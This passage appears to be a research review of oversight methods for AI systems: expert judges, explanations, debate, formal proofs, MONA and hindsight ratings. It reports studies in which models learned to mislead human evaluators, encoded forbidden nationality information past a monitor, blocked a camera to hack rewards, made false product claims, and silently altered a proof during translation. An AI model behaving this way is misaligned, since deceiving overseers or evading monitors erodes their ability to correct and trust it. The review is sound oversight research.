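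Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, found that a judge can need help much more often on unfamiliar work. They had a cheap judge, JEV, refer its uncertain cases to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 1,610 comparisons from familiar benchmarks, JEV referred 31% of cases, and the two judges together were 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. On two new kinds of task, the pair matched GPT-6's accuracy, but JEV referred 74% of cases, which left a saving of only a quarter of the cost. JEV fell behind most on tasks such as mathematics and code, where a judge has to work out the verdict instead of reading it off the text. Predicting the consequences of a research plan is probably more like those tasks.

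The time required adds up quickly if the expert is human. In the training run where 18.3% of pairs went to the judge, Xu and colleagues sent it 21,363 comparisons. A person who spent five minutes on each would need about 1,780 hours, roughly a working year, and this was for a small model trained on about 20,000 requests. An overseer could save time by asking once about a class of similar actions, but it would then have to decide which actions are similar.

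### When the expert cannot tell either

An expert's opinion becomes worthless before its accuracy falls to that of a pure guess. In the choice between F and N, suppose the expert identifies the true case with the same probability a, whether it is good or bad. With a = 0.9, the average result is 8.8, so asking is worth 1.8 points instead of 2.5. Below about 64% accuracy, asking is worth nothing, because N's expected value is still above 5 even after the expert warns against it, and the overseer would choose N anyway.

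The expert may also be confident when it is only guessing. When Li, Miao and colleagues asked language models to judge ordinary prose without a reference answer, every judge they tested was confident, but its accuracy was close to chance. Passing such a case up a chain of judges would produce a firm verdict that gives the overseer no real information. An expert that can abstain prevents this, but the overseer still has to decide how to score the action.

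Research on *monitored* decision problems, in which an agent cannot always see its reward, describes this situation formally. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a supervisor who leaves the room. The agent stops seeing rewards, but its task has not changed, so it should not treat a missing reward as zero. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent incurs a penalty for switching monitoring on. It has to do so at first to learn where the reward is, but the best policy afterwards is to collect the reward with monitoring off. This is a reason for an overseer not to penalize the agent for using supervision, since an agent that has learned to avoid supervision is harder to correct if the task changes.

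*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem hopeless if nobody can ever observe the reward. The effects of an action may become visible later even if no expert can foresee them, so such an action is not necessarily hopeless in this sense. Until then, the overseer can limit the possible damage, as the cautious agents did when they chose low-stakes digits because they had no help. A research group might approve a small, reversible version of a plan that no expert can assess, or ask the agent for an explanation that the group can check.

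## Demanding a justification: explanations, debate and checkable proof

A research group applies a justification requirement when it asks its AI system to explain a plan that no expert can assess. The group can then approve a good unfamiliar action even if nobody knew the answer beforehand, but it can also approve a bad one that has a convincing explanation.

### What a check is worth

Suppose an overseer choosing between F (worth 5) and N (worth 10 with probability 0.9, otherwise −20) uses N if the agent's explanation passes a check, and F if it fails. The check catches 80% of the bad cases but also rejects 10% of the good ones. The average value is then

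0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5) + 0.1 × (0.2 × (−20) + 0.8 × 5) = 8.55

This is 1.55 more than the overseer would get by always using N, and 0.95 less than with an infallible expert. The table shows what happens if bad cases are more common, and if the agent learns to write explanations that hide most of them. Bad cases may be more common once an agent has searched for actions that score well.

| Share of bad cases | Always F | Always N | Check catches 80% of bad cases | Check catches 20% of bad cases |
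|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 7 | 8.55 | 7.05 |
| 40% | 5 | −2 | 5.7 | −0.3 |

The value of the check depends on how much more often good actions pass it than bad ones. N is worth choosing over F only if good actions outnumber bad ones by more than five to one. If 40% of actions are bad, the odds that an action is good start at 1.5 to one. Good actions pass the first check 90% of the time and bad ones 20% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, to 6.75 to one. Bad actions pass the second check 80% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, from 1.5 to about 1.7 to one. An overseer who knew this would ignore the explanation and use F. An overseer who still trusts the check as if it caught 80% of bad actions loses by doing so. When 40% of actions are bad, the overseer does better to ignore the check if it catches fewer than 73% of them.

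### Two objections to relying on explanations

Dai suggested scoring unexplained actions low, and said the agent could supply a rationale as a hint for the overseer. Christiano saw two problems with this. The first is that an overseer sometimes needs a hint about why an action is *bad*, and an agent that wants approval has no reason to give one. Another agent could supply the criticism, as in debate, but Christiano said it was still an open question whether debate works.

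The second problem is that an agent can know things from complicated regularities in its training data, and hints aren't enough to show these to the overseer. Suppose an agent has learned from a million laboratory tests which compounds tend to work as drugs. Its confidence in a new compound may come from thousands of weak correlations, none of which is convincing alone. It can truthfully say that similar compounds have worked, but it could say the same about many useless ones. The same correlations may also suggest that the compound is dangerous, and the agent could leave this out of its explanation without saying anything false.

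Dai thought an explanation might simply point to evidence that an action works, but a security measure can have the same track record whether it stops attacks or disables the system that detects them.

MONA removes one way to abuse explanations. Since the agent gains nothing from approval at later steps, it has no reason to spend ten steps winning the overseer's trust so that the eleventh explanation will pass. Its only incentive to mislead is to win approval for the current step, and a longer explanation gives it more room to do so. This fits Farquhar and colleagues' warning that explanations can make single-step reward hacking more likely. They also say that MONA cannot prevent sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells people what they want to hear, because it takes only a single reply.

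When someone asked whether MONA training would produce actions that fool the judge, one researcher on the project replied that a single step is still harder to fake than the result of a task lasting weeks. He accepted that a sufficiently intelligent agent, or a sufficiently long chain of reasoning, might confuse the rater so much that the scores no longer reflected usefulness. Another participant pointed out that if a weak judge starts rewarding ideas it cannot follow, the agent has no reason to supply ones that work, since impressive-sounding nonsense gets the same reward.

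### How training made wrong answers more convincing

An early experiment found that ordinary training of a language model can make people worse at catching its mistakes, even if nobody intends it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used rewards designed to resemble human ratings to train language models that were small by current standards. They then paid people to judge the models' work from before and after this training, without telling them which was which.

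In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Evaluators could consult the passage but had only three minutes. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to read it and run tests on it. A pilot study had found that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so training rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

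| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, ratings of general chatbot replies | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators also approved more answers overall, by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively, while correctness barely improved. On programs, their catch rate fell from about 70% to 52%. If the catch rate of the overseer of F and N fell by the same amount, with 40% of cases bad and 10% of good cases rejected, the average value would fall from 4.7 to 2.9.

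The trained models were better at defending wrong answers. Their invented evidence was more plausible, their arguments contradicted themselves less often, and their fallacies were harder to spot. Their wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, and were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on those tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds on average against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so asking an overseer to try a little harder would probably not have solved the problem.

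When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. So the problem seems to come from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. But the experiment did not compare evaluators of different ability, and all of them worked under short time limits, so it does not show how much a team of specialists with a week to check each argument would be misled.

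### More claims, whether true or false

More recent models can be more persuasive than expert human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with a persuader. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters did, though the debaters included four world champions and had prepared for about eight hours. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. They gave about 15 pence more on average after talking to an AI than after talking to a professional canvasser.

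The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than coached debaters. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05. Their feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

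These participants rated policies and gave to charity, so the experiments don't directly measure how a research group would judge an AI's plan, and a research group could also look claims up. A correlation across 13 groups also cannot show that adding a false claim makes an argument more persuasive. The results are still a strong reason not to score an explanation by how convincing or informative it feels.

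Limiting the number of claims in an explanation might help. Suppose a plan depends on one false claim, and an overseer has time to check ten claims chosen at random. The overseer has a 27% chance of checking the false claim if the explanation contains 37 claims, and an 83% chance if it contains 12. Such a limit would put an honest agent with a complicated case at a disadvantage, unless the agent could identify the few claims on which the plan depends.

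An AI's persuasive effect on an overseer might also fade with time, but probably too slowly to help. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In training, an overseer's score affects the agent long before then.

### Giving the overseer a critic

Debate is meant to address Christiano's first objection by rewarding a second AI for finding flaws. Two models argue for opposing answers, a judge picks a winner, and training rewards that model. The method works only if it is easier to expose a bad argument than to defend one.

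For the choice between F and N, the second model would argue that N is bad. If 40% of cases are bad and the agent is persuasive, this could raise the catch rate from 20% back to 80%, and the average value from −0.3 to 5.7. But a persuasive critic can also persuade the overseer to reject good actions. If the share of good cases rejected rises from 10% to 30%, the average value drops to 5.1, barely better than always choosing F.

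*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reports the best-known experiment. Judges answered questions about stories they could not read. Two language models that had read the story argued for different answers, and software checked whether their quotations appeared in the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. Weaker language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy, whereas training that made a model more persuasive had lowered the accuracy of Wen and colleagues' evaluators. Those evaluators heard only one side, and nobody checked its quotations for them.

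Some of this benefit comes from the debaters' access to the story. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) tested language models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Judges did better with debate than alone when the debaters could see a text that the judges could not, but results were mixed when judges and debaters had the same information. An overseer of an unfamiliar research plan may lack a fact that a debater can quote, or it may have all the facts but be unable to work out what follows from them. The evidence for debate is weaker in the second case.

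*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested debate on claims about Covid-19 rather than on stories. People judged the claims more accurately after hearing two opposing AI advisers than after hearing one. Experts already knew the answers, which made it possible to measure accuracy but also made the claims easier to argue about than the consequences of an untried action.

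In theory, a dishonest debater can split the argument for a false conclusion into so many plausible steps that the honest debater knows one must be wrong but cannot find it without an impractical amount of computation. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a form of debate in which the honest side needs only about as much computation as its opponent. The proof assumes that small errors in the estimated probabilities of the steps do not change the conclusion, which is a demanding condition for long chains of reasoning. If a plan needs 50 independent steps to go right and each is estimated to have a 99% chance, the plan's estimated chance of success is about 61%. If the true figure for each step is 97%, the plan's chance of success is about 22%.

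The MONA researcher who defended single-step approval also suggested having copies of the agent debate each step in front of a human, though he noted the copies might collude. Wen and colleagues complained in 2024 that most studies of AI-assisted evaluation did not test their methods on subtle, misleading errors. An overseer who relies on debate needs it to be tested on such errors, because the critic has to find errors that training has made hard to see.

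### Training an agent to be easy to check

Developers can also train the agent to write explanations that are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model learned two roles. In the helpful role, it earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in the sneaky role, for wrong ones that the verifier accepted. The researchers then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

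As training went on, people working under time limits got better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones. Rewarding the helpful model for being correct as well as convincing therefore made its solutions easier to check, and the researchers could do this because they knew the right answers. The helpful model also solved fewer problems than a model trained for correctness alone, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. An overseer who cannot tell which unfamiliar actions are good cannot assign the helpful and sneaky roles, and would have to hope that habits learned on school mathematics carry over to those actions.

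Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment avoided this problem when a model called a program buggy, because the checker could run the failing input without following the model's reasoning or having seen a similar bug before. But the models could bluff by calling a program correct, which required no evidence. A justification requirement has the same loophole if an agent can choose to make a claim that needs no evidence.

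### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers a justification that works for claims of both kinds. In the programming language Lean, an author can write a theorem and its proof so precisely that a computer can check every step. Finding the proof may take enormous skill, but checking it doesn't require trusting the author or knowing the method, even if the proof is very strange.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it had not released. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Some of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports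 that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version.

Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after their release because a wrong sign had invalidated a central argument, on which two of the papers depended. OpenAI also revised 14 others. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but the true error rate could be much higher, since this figure includes only mistakes already found. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

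Townsend's suggestion amounts to a strict justification requirement, and how much good work it would hold back depends on how many of the other results are right. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. If he is right, most of the work held back for lacking a Lean proof would be good.

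The F and N example shows when that price is worth paying. Suppose the overseer accepts N only with a formal proof, that no bad case can ever have one, and that the agent can produce one for 42% of the good cases. With 10% bad cases, the average value is

0.9 × (0.42 × 10 + 0.58 × 5) + 0.1 × 5 = 6.89

This is slightly worse than always using N, and well below the 8.55 from the fallible check of explanations. With 40% bad cases, the proof requirement gives 6.26 and the fallible check gives 5.7. If the agent becomes extremely persuasive, the proof requirement still gives 6.26, whereas the fallible check then gives −0.3. Formal proof is therefore most useful when the agent searches hard and argues well, even if it excludes many good actions.

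### What a checked proof leaves open

A Lean check confirms a formal statement, but someone still has to check that it is the statement the overseer cares about. Suppose an agent proves that its new sorting program always returns a list in the right order. A program that always returns an empty list also satisfies this requirement. The overseer also needs a proof that the output contains the same items as the input, and perhaps that the program leaves other files alone. These requirements are often much easier to read than the program, but checking the proofs won't reveal a requirement that the overseer forgot to include.

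The written explanation can also differ from the formal proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the correct value is 1. When asked to translate this argument into Lean, ChatGPT replaced it with a correct proof based on (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change. The Lean proof passed the computer check, but anyone who took that as confirmation of the written argument would have been misled.

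They found similar mismatches in a much more important case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) presented a written proof and a Lean version. At one point, the written proof bounds the first m derivatives of one function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The Lean version uses a different route that needs m + 5, so the result it proves is weaker. A mathematician who used the stronger bound in other work would have no machine-checked support for it.

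Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch matters little to an overseer who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but much more to one who wants to learn the method and use it to judge the agent's next idea.

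A proof that a theorem is true also does not predict whether anyone will need it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his own field and found only seven relevant, one of which had a Lean proof. Most research plans also depend on facts about the world that no formal proof can supply. An agent could prove that an accelerator's control software never sets the voltage above a certain limit, but not that the accelerator will lead to a discovery.

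### Measuring whether explanations carry information

A justification adds information if good actions pass the overseer's check more often than bad ones. If both pass equally often, even a detailed justification only persuades the overseer. The overseer can measure the difference in pass rates by including actions already known to be good or bad. If bad actions start to pass almost as often as good ones later in training, the overseer should stop giving actions higher scores for their explanations.

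The bad actions in this test should come from the agent in training, since errors that people plant may be easier to catch. An earlier detector used a model's internal activity to identify faulty programs from a deliberately corrupted model, and scored 99.3% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. When Wen and colleagues tried an improved version on their own model, which had learned to mislead people through ordinary training, it did little better than guessing.

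The test also needs a reliable way to label actions as good or bad. Hidden tests and known answers can provide the labels for programs and mathematics problems, but to label a research plan, the overseer may have to wait until someone has carried it out.

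## Letting outcomes decide: the loan and gridworld experiments

If an overseer can't judge the explanation for a plan until it sees the plan's results, it might as well score the plan on those results. Nobody then has to predict anything or follow an argument. AlphaGo learned Move 37 this way, and it seems a research group could likewise try out whatever its AI system proposes that nobody can assess, and score what happens.

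This works only if the results show what the group cares about. If the unfamiliar action N turns out badly 40% of the time, its true average score is −2, compared with 5 for the familiar action F. But if every bad result looks like a 10 to the overseer, N's measured average stays at 10 no matter how many trials the overseer runs.

An imperfect disguise can still mislead the overseer. If a fraction h of the bad results look like 10 and the rest show up as −20, the measured average is 12h − 2, which exceeds 5 once h is above 7/12, or about 58%. The overseer would then train the agent towards N despite recognizing as many as four in ten of the bad results as bad. Training also tends to raise h, because it reinforces the bad actions that look good and discourages those that look bad.

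### Six ways to build approval

An overseer can also score an action using both predictions and outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. They differ in how much the approval depends on what happens after the action. Suppose an AI running a company proposes an unusual corporate structure, and nobody is sure whether the structure would make the company more efficient or merely hide its debts.

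The most cautious overseer imagines having to finish the task alone, and approves the structure only if it would help with that. Since the overseer doesn't know how to use such a structure, the proposal scores low even if the AI would know what to do next. Farquhar and colleagues consider this too restrictive in most cases. They expect the overseer should often predict how useful the structure would be if the AI carried on, without watching what the AI does. The overseer then approves the proposal whenever it can see why the structure should help.

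The overseer can instead delegate the prediction to a research team or a prediction market, in which people bet on what will happen and the price serves as a forecast. This allows more unfamiliar actions, because the forecasters may understand actions the overseer doesn't. But the overseer then has to make sure they are forecasting what it wants to know.

The remaining methods use outcomes. The overseer can finish the task itself, in an accurate simulator or in the real world, and score the structure by the result. The overseer is unlikely to commit fraud on purpose, but the AI could set things up so that the overseer hides the debts without noticing. The overseer can also let the AI finish the task in the simulator. This gives the AI nearly the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning, except that it gains nothing from weaknesses the simulator leaves out, such as a careless auditor.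 Letting the AI finish in the real world and scoring it on the results is ordinary reinforcement learning.

| Source of the approval | A good structure the overseer doesn't understand | A fraud the overseer doesn't notice |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer imagines finishing the task | Low | Low |
| Overseer predicts how the AI will do | Low | Low, unless it looks useful |
| Research team or prediction market | High if the forecasters understand it | High if they forecast only the profit |
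| Overseer finishes the task | High if the overseer happens to use it well | High if the overseer commits it unknowingly |
| AI finishes the task in a simulator | High | High if the simulator allows it |
| AI finishes the task in the real world | High | High |

Methods that score unfamiliar good actions highly therefore tend to score unfamiliar frauds highly too. Farquhar and colleagues left testing the whole range to others, but they ran one experiment in which outcomes affected the approval.

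### The loan experiment

In the Loan Applications experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) summarises the relevant facts in an invented application for a $5,000 loan, then accepts or rejects the applicant using only this summary. The designers don't want nationality to influence the decision, so a separate copy of the model, which training does not change, reads each summary and lowers the summary's score for any mention or hint of nationality.

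The data are set up so that an agent scores higher if it cheats by using nationality. The researchers labelled each application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed a random 30% of the labels. They made every applicant labelled "accept" Welsh and every applicant labelled "reject" English. Cash flow therefore predicts the label 70% of the time, and nationality predicts it 100% of the time. A decision earns 1 if it matches the label and −1 if it doesn't, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A higher average suggests that nationality is influencing the agent's decisions.

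Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent's average reward rose above 0.4, the most a fair agent can earn, while the monitor penalised almost nothing. The agent's summaries carried the forbidden information in a form the monitor missed. To confirm this, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in the applications and kept the original labels. The ordinary agent's reward fell sharply, while the MONA agent's, which had been about 0.4, hardly changed.

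In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The agent still passed the information on covertly, so the monitor may not be what taught the model to conceal nationality. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training, and that this shaped what it learned.

In these runs, the score for a summary did not depend on the later decision. The researchers then had a frozen model, which was not updated during training, read each summary and make a decision, and they used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. The agent could no longer gain by cooperating with its own later self, but it quickly learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to the rewarded answer, and the decisions again depended on nationality. This corresponds to the overseer in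 the company example who commits the fraud unknowingly.

Another measurement helps explain why this happened so easily. The researchers gave the ordinary agent's summaries from different stages of training to a frozen model and compared its decisions with the agent's. The frozen model did almost as well as the agent early on, but earned only about half as much towards the end. So the ordinary agent first found a hack that worked even on a reader that hadn't trained with the writer, and only later found a better one that required the two to learn together. Using a frozen reader for approval blocks the later hack but directly rewards the earlier one.

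MONA's good result may also be partly due to the limits of the training. Filan pointed out that a summary could reveal nationality by accident, since any change in an application may slightly alter how the model describes it. MONA still rewards the decision step for using such clues. Lindner guessed that the training was too weak, or the model not good enough at decoding, for this to happen, but thought it might happen with stronger optimisation. The risk is greatest when the forbidden fact is simple, such as which of two nationalities an applicant has, because a more complicated message is much less likely to leak by chance.

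### Foreseeing the profit but not the fraud

Filan noticed that MONA seems to fail only when the overseer foresees an action's benefit but not its harm. An overseer might approve the unusual corporate structure if it foresees that profits will rise but not that they will rise through fraud. An overseer that doesn't foresee the profits has no reason to approve the structure, and one that foresees both the profits and the fraud will disapprove.

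Better forecasting can therefore make an overseer less safe. Suppose an overseer approves an action whenever it foresees the profits but not the fraud. A novice who foresees the profits 5% of the time and never recognises the fraud approves the action 5% of the time. A good forecaster who foresees the profits 90% of the time, but then recognises the fraud only 20% of the time, approves it 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time. An expert who foresees the profits 95% of the time, and then recognises the fraud 95% of the time, approves it about 5% of the time. A developer who replaced the novice with the forecaster would see better predictions and might mistake them for better oversight.

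A prediction market could easily end up in the forecaster's position, because it pays traders only for being right about a stated quantity. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that in the loan task, some traders might notice that a summary reveals the applicant's nationality and bet on a high reward. They would not have to mention that the designers would object, so the overseer would see a high price and approve the summary. The overseer could have traders bet on a better question, such as whether an audit will find that nationality influenced the decision, but then its approval would depend entirely on the audit.

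Lindner accepted the market example but doubted that this mixture is common in a person. He expects that people who imagine how a plan will unfold will usually either miss the hack entirely or understand it well enough to dislike it. He couldn't think of a convincing case where someone predicts the future very well but fails to see that the path is bad. A market might also be safe if all its traders were equally unaware of the hack, but it could fail if some noticed.

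Filan then gave an example that doesn't involve a market, in which the AI delegates the work to a contractor or another program with instructions to maximise profit. The overseer knows the contractor's goal, so it can correctly predict that profits will rise without knowing how the contractor will raise them. A ban on delegating to other optimisers would be hard to apply, since so many ordinary activities involve asking someone to pursue a goal. Lindner replied that such an overseer is really approving anything that serves the final reward, so the outcome has entered the score early. He called this the key problem in choosing an approval signal and said he had no general answer.

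This matters for human overseers of research, because a group leader who has seen many projects may be able to tell that a new method will produce a publishable result long before anyone can say whether the result will be true.

### How far ahead the agent may plan

The loan task has only two steps. To study longer hacks, Farquhar and colleagues used Camera Dropbox, a puzzle based on a 2015 proposal by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. An agent pushes two boxes around a four-by-four grid with a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera watches the hole from the other end of the row. The designers want only one box in the hole, so the episode ends when the camera sees a box go in. But the agent earns a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. If it first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can get both boxes into the hole before the episode ends.

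Suppose the intended solution takes 8 steps and the hack takes 20. The intended solution earns 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 and the hack earns 2 − 0.20 = 1.80, so an agent that plans far enough ahead will block the camera. In the main experiments, approval came from the expected future reward of a policy that always behaves as intended. Blocking the camera does not help that policy deliver its single box, so the action earns no extra approval, and an agent that looks one step ahead has no reason to take it.

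The agent can also plan over an intermediate number of steps, M, which the researchers call M-step myopia. At time t it then maximises the expected value of

rᴵₜ + γ rᴵₜ₊₁ + … + γᴹ⁻¹ rᴵₜ₊ₘ₋₁ + rᴬ

where rᴬ is the approval for whatever comes after those M steps. With M = 1 this is MONA, and with M equal to the whole episode, 50 steps in this case, it amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. A small γ would also make an agent short-sighted, but distant rewards would still count for a little. Here, rewards beyond the horizon count for nothing in the objective at step t.

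With perfect approval, the agent behaved as intended from M = 1 until the horizon was long enough to connect blocking the camera with the second box. It started hacking at shorter horizons when the hack took fewer steps from its starting position.

The researchers then added random noise to the approval. Noise matters in this puzzle because the approvals for useful and useless steps differ by only about 0.02. A step towards the goal saves the well-behaved policy one future step, worth 0.01, and a step away adds one. In one test the noise had a standard deviation of 0.9, so an agent that looks one step ahead would mostly follow the noise. An agent with a longer horizon can take into account the reward of 1 for the box itself.

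Noisy approval therefore raised the shortest horizon at which the agent was competent, but it had much less effect on the horizon at which hacking began, which depends on how long the hack takes to yield reward. Lindner was surprised by how little harm the noise did. The range of horizons that gave good behaviour shrank but stayed fairly wide, and he mentioned about 5 to 15 steps as an example. The range was wider still when blocking the camera took more boxes. But outside a puzzle, designers won't know how long the shortest hack is, so they would have to guess low.

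Very noisy approval could be worse than none. Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the puzzle at all, but it avoided hacking better than an agent with very noisy approval. In this puzzle at least, an overseer who could only guess about the future would have done less harm by abstaining and letting the agent learn from rewards a few steps away.

The researchers also used MONA to train an agent whose starting policy hacked every time. The agent stopped hacking and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent that started from scratch. So MONA can remove a hack that an agent has already learned, as well as keep an agent from discovering one.

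Random noise is a mild form of error, as Lindner acknowledged when Filan objected that human mistakes have a structure. An overseer who liked to see boxes lined up against the right-hand wall might consistently add 0.05 to the score of the step that blocks the camera. That bias would be far smaller than the noise in the experiment, but larger than the usual difference between a good step and a bad one, and it would always push the score in the same direction. It is an open question whether human overseers have biases that happen to favour the preparations for a hack. Lindner hopes that people will correct such biases when someone points them out.

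### Replacing the perfect overseer with a learned one

The perfect approval came from a policy trained on the true goal, and no real overseer has such a policy. In March 2026, Heath tried to replace that approval with two simple learned classifiers. One estimates the probability that an action, taken at a given time in a given position, belongs to an episode of intended behaviour. The other estimates the probability that it belongs to a hack. The approval is the first probability minus the second, so an action with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 gets 0.5.

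| Training | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data the original researchers released, and only the last comes from Heath's own training. That run used 512 samples for the classifiers. Its 1,536 training steps may have covered as few as 30 complete episodes of 50 steps each, whereas the original million steps allowed for at least 20,000. None of Heath's runs went beyond 3,072 steps, and he tried most settings only once.

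The agent's average true return was −0.363. An agent that wanders for all 50 steps without delivering a box gets −0.5, so this one was mostly reaching the step limit without delivering one. Heath concedes that the classifiers may have been too weak to train any coherent behaviour, good or bad. His experiment therefore provides almost no evidence that learned approval is safe, although it shows that the software works and that the comparison could be run for longer.

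A longer run would also have to address the classifiers' training labels, which already distinguished hacks from intended behaviour. An overseer facing an unfamiliar hack would not have that information, and might label the episode a success because the reward was high. It would be more informative to train the classifiers with the hacks mislabelled as successes and see how soon the agent starts to block the camera.

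### The case for hindsight

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) take nearly the opposite view. They argue that scoring an AI's advice before anyone sees the consequences is itself a cause of reward hacking, and that overseers should see at least simulated consequences first.

The main example is a shopping assistant. A customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer has it. An assistant trained on immediate ratings claims that two of them do. The customer is pleased, buys one and regrets it. The immediate rating depends on the customer's forecast, which the assistant has just influenced. Suppose a suitable television at the best price is worth 1 to the customer and an unsuitable one −1. A customer who has become 90% sure that the television is suitable expects a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, but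 the true value is −1.

In hindsight simulation, another model predicts what the customer will do and how it will turn out, and the evaluator sees this prediction before giving a rating. The model can predict whether the television meets the customer's requirement without reference to the conversation, so the assistant gains nothing by making false claims about the television. Liang and colleagues show that this holds even if the assistant's own model of the world supplies the prediction. When they trained on immediate ratings from simulated customers, satisfaction rose while the true value of the purchases fell below zero. Both rose when they trained on hindsight ratings instead.

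They then tested two trained assistants with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met their requirement, and rated the service again.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value to the customer, −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
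| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could not tell the two assistants apart until they saw the results. The differences after that were large, but the assistants' replies were written in advance, so everyone with the same assistant and scenario chose from the same texts. This makes the study closer to ten comparisons than to 200, so its very small p-values overstate the evidence. However, Liang and colleagues say that the assistant trained with hindsight was consistently ahead across the scenarios.

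Farquhar and colleagues reply that misleading a customer is a single-step hack, and that using hindsight to prevent it invites multi-step hacks like the one in the loan task. They would rather keep approval based on foresight and deal with single-step hacks in other ways.

The two experiments conflict less than this exchange suggests, because their outcomes measured different things. In the shop, the evaluator learned whether the television had the feature the customer wanted. In the loan task, the outcome was agreement with biased labels, and the designers did not want the agent to use nationality to achieve it. Hindsight can't correct a faulty measure of success, even though it can correct a false impression the agent has given. For example, a simulated annual report for the company with the unusual structure would still mislead an overseer if it left out the hidden debts.

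Simulation does have an advantage over waiting for real outcomes. Filan imagined an AI that develops a mildly toxic chemical which makes its overseer feel good and approve of everything. Lindner replied that someone who watched this happen in a simulation would be more suspicious than someone who rated the AI after taking the chemical. A simulation also avoids exposing anyone to the chemical.

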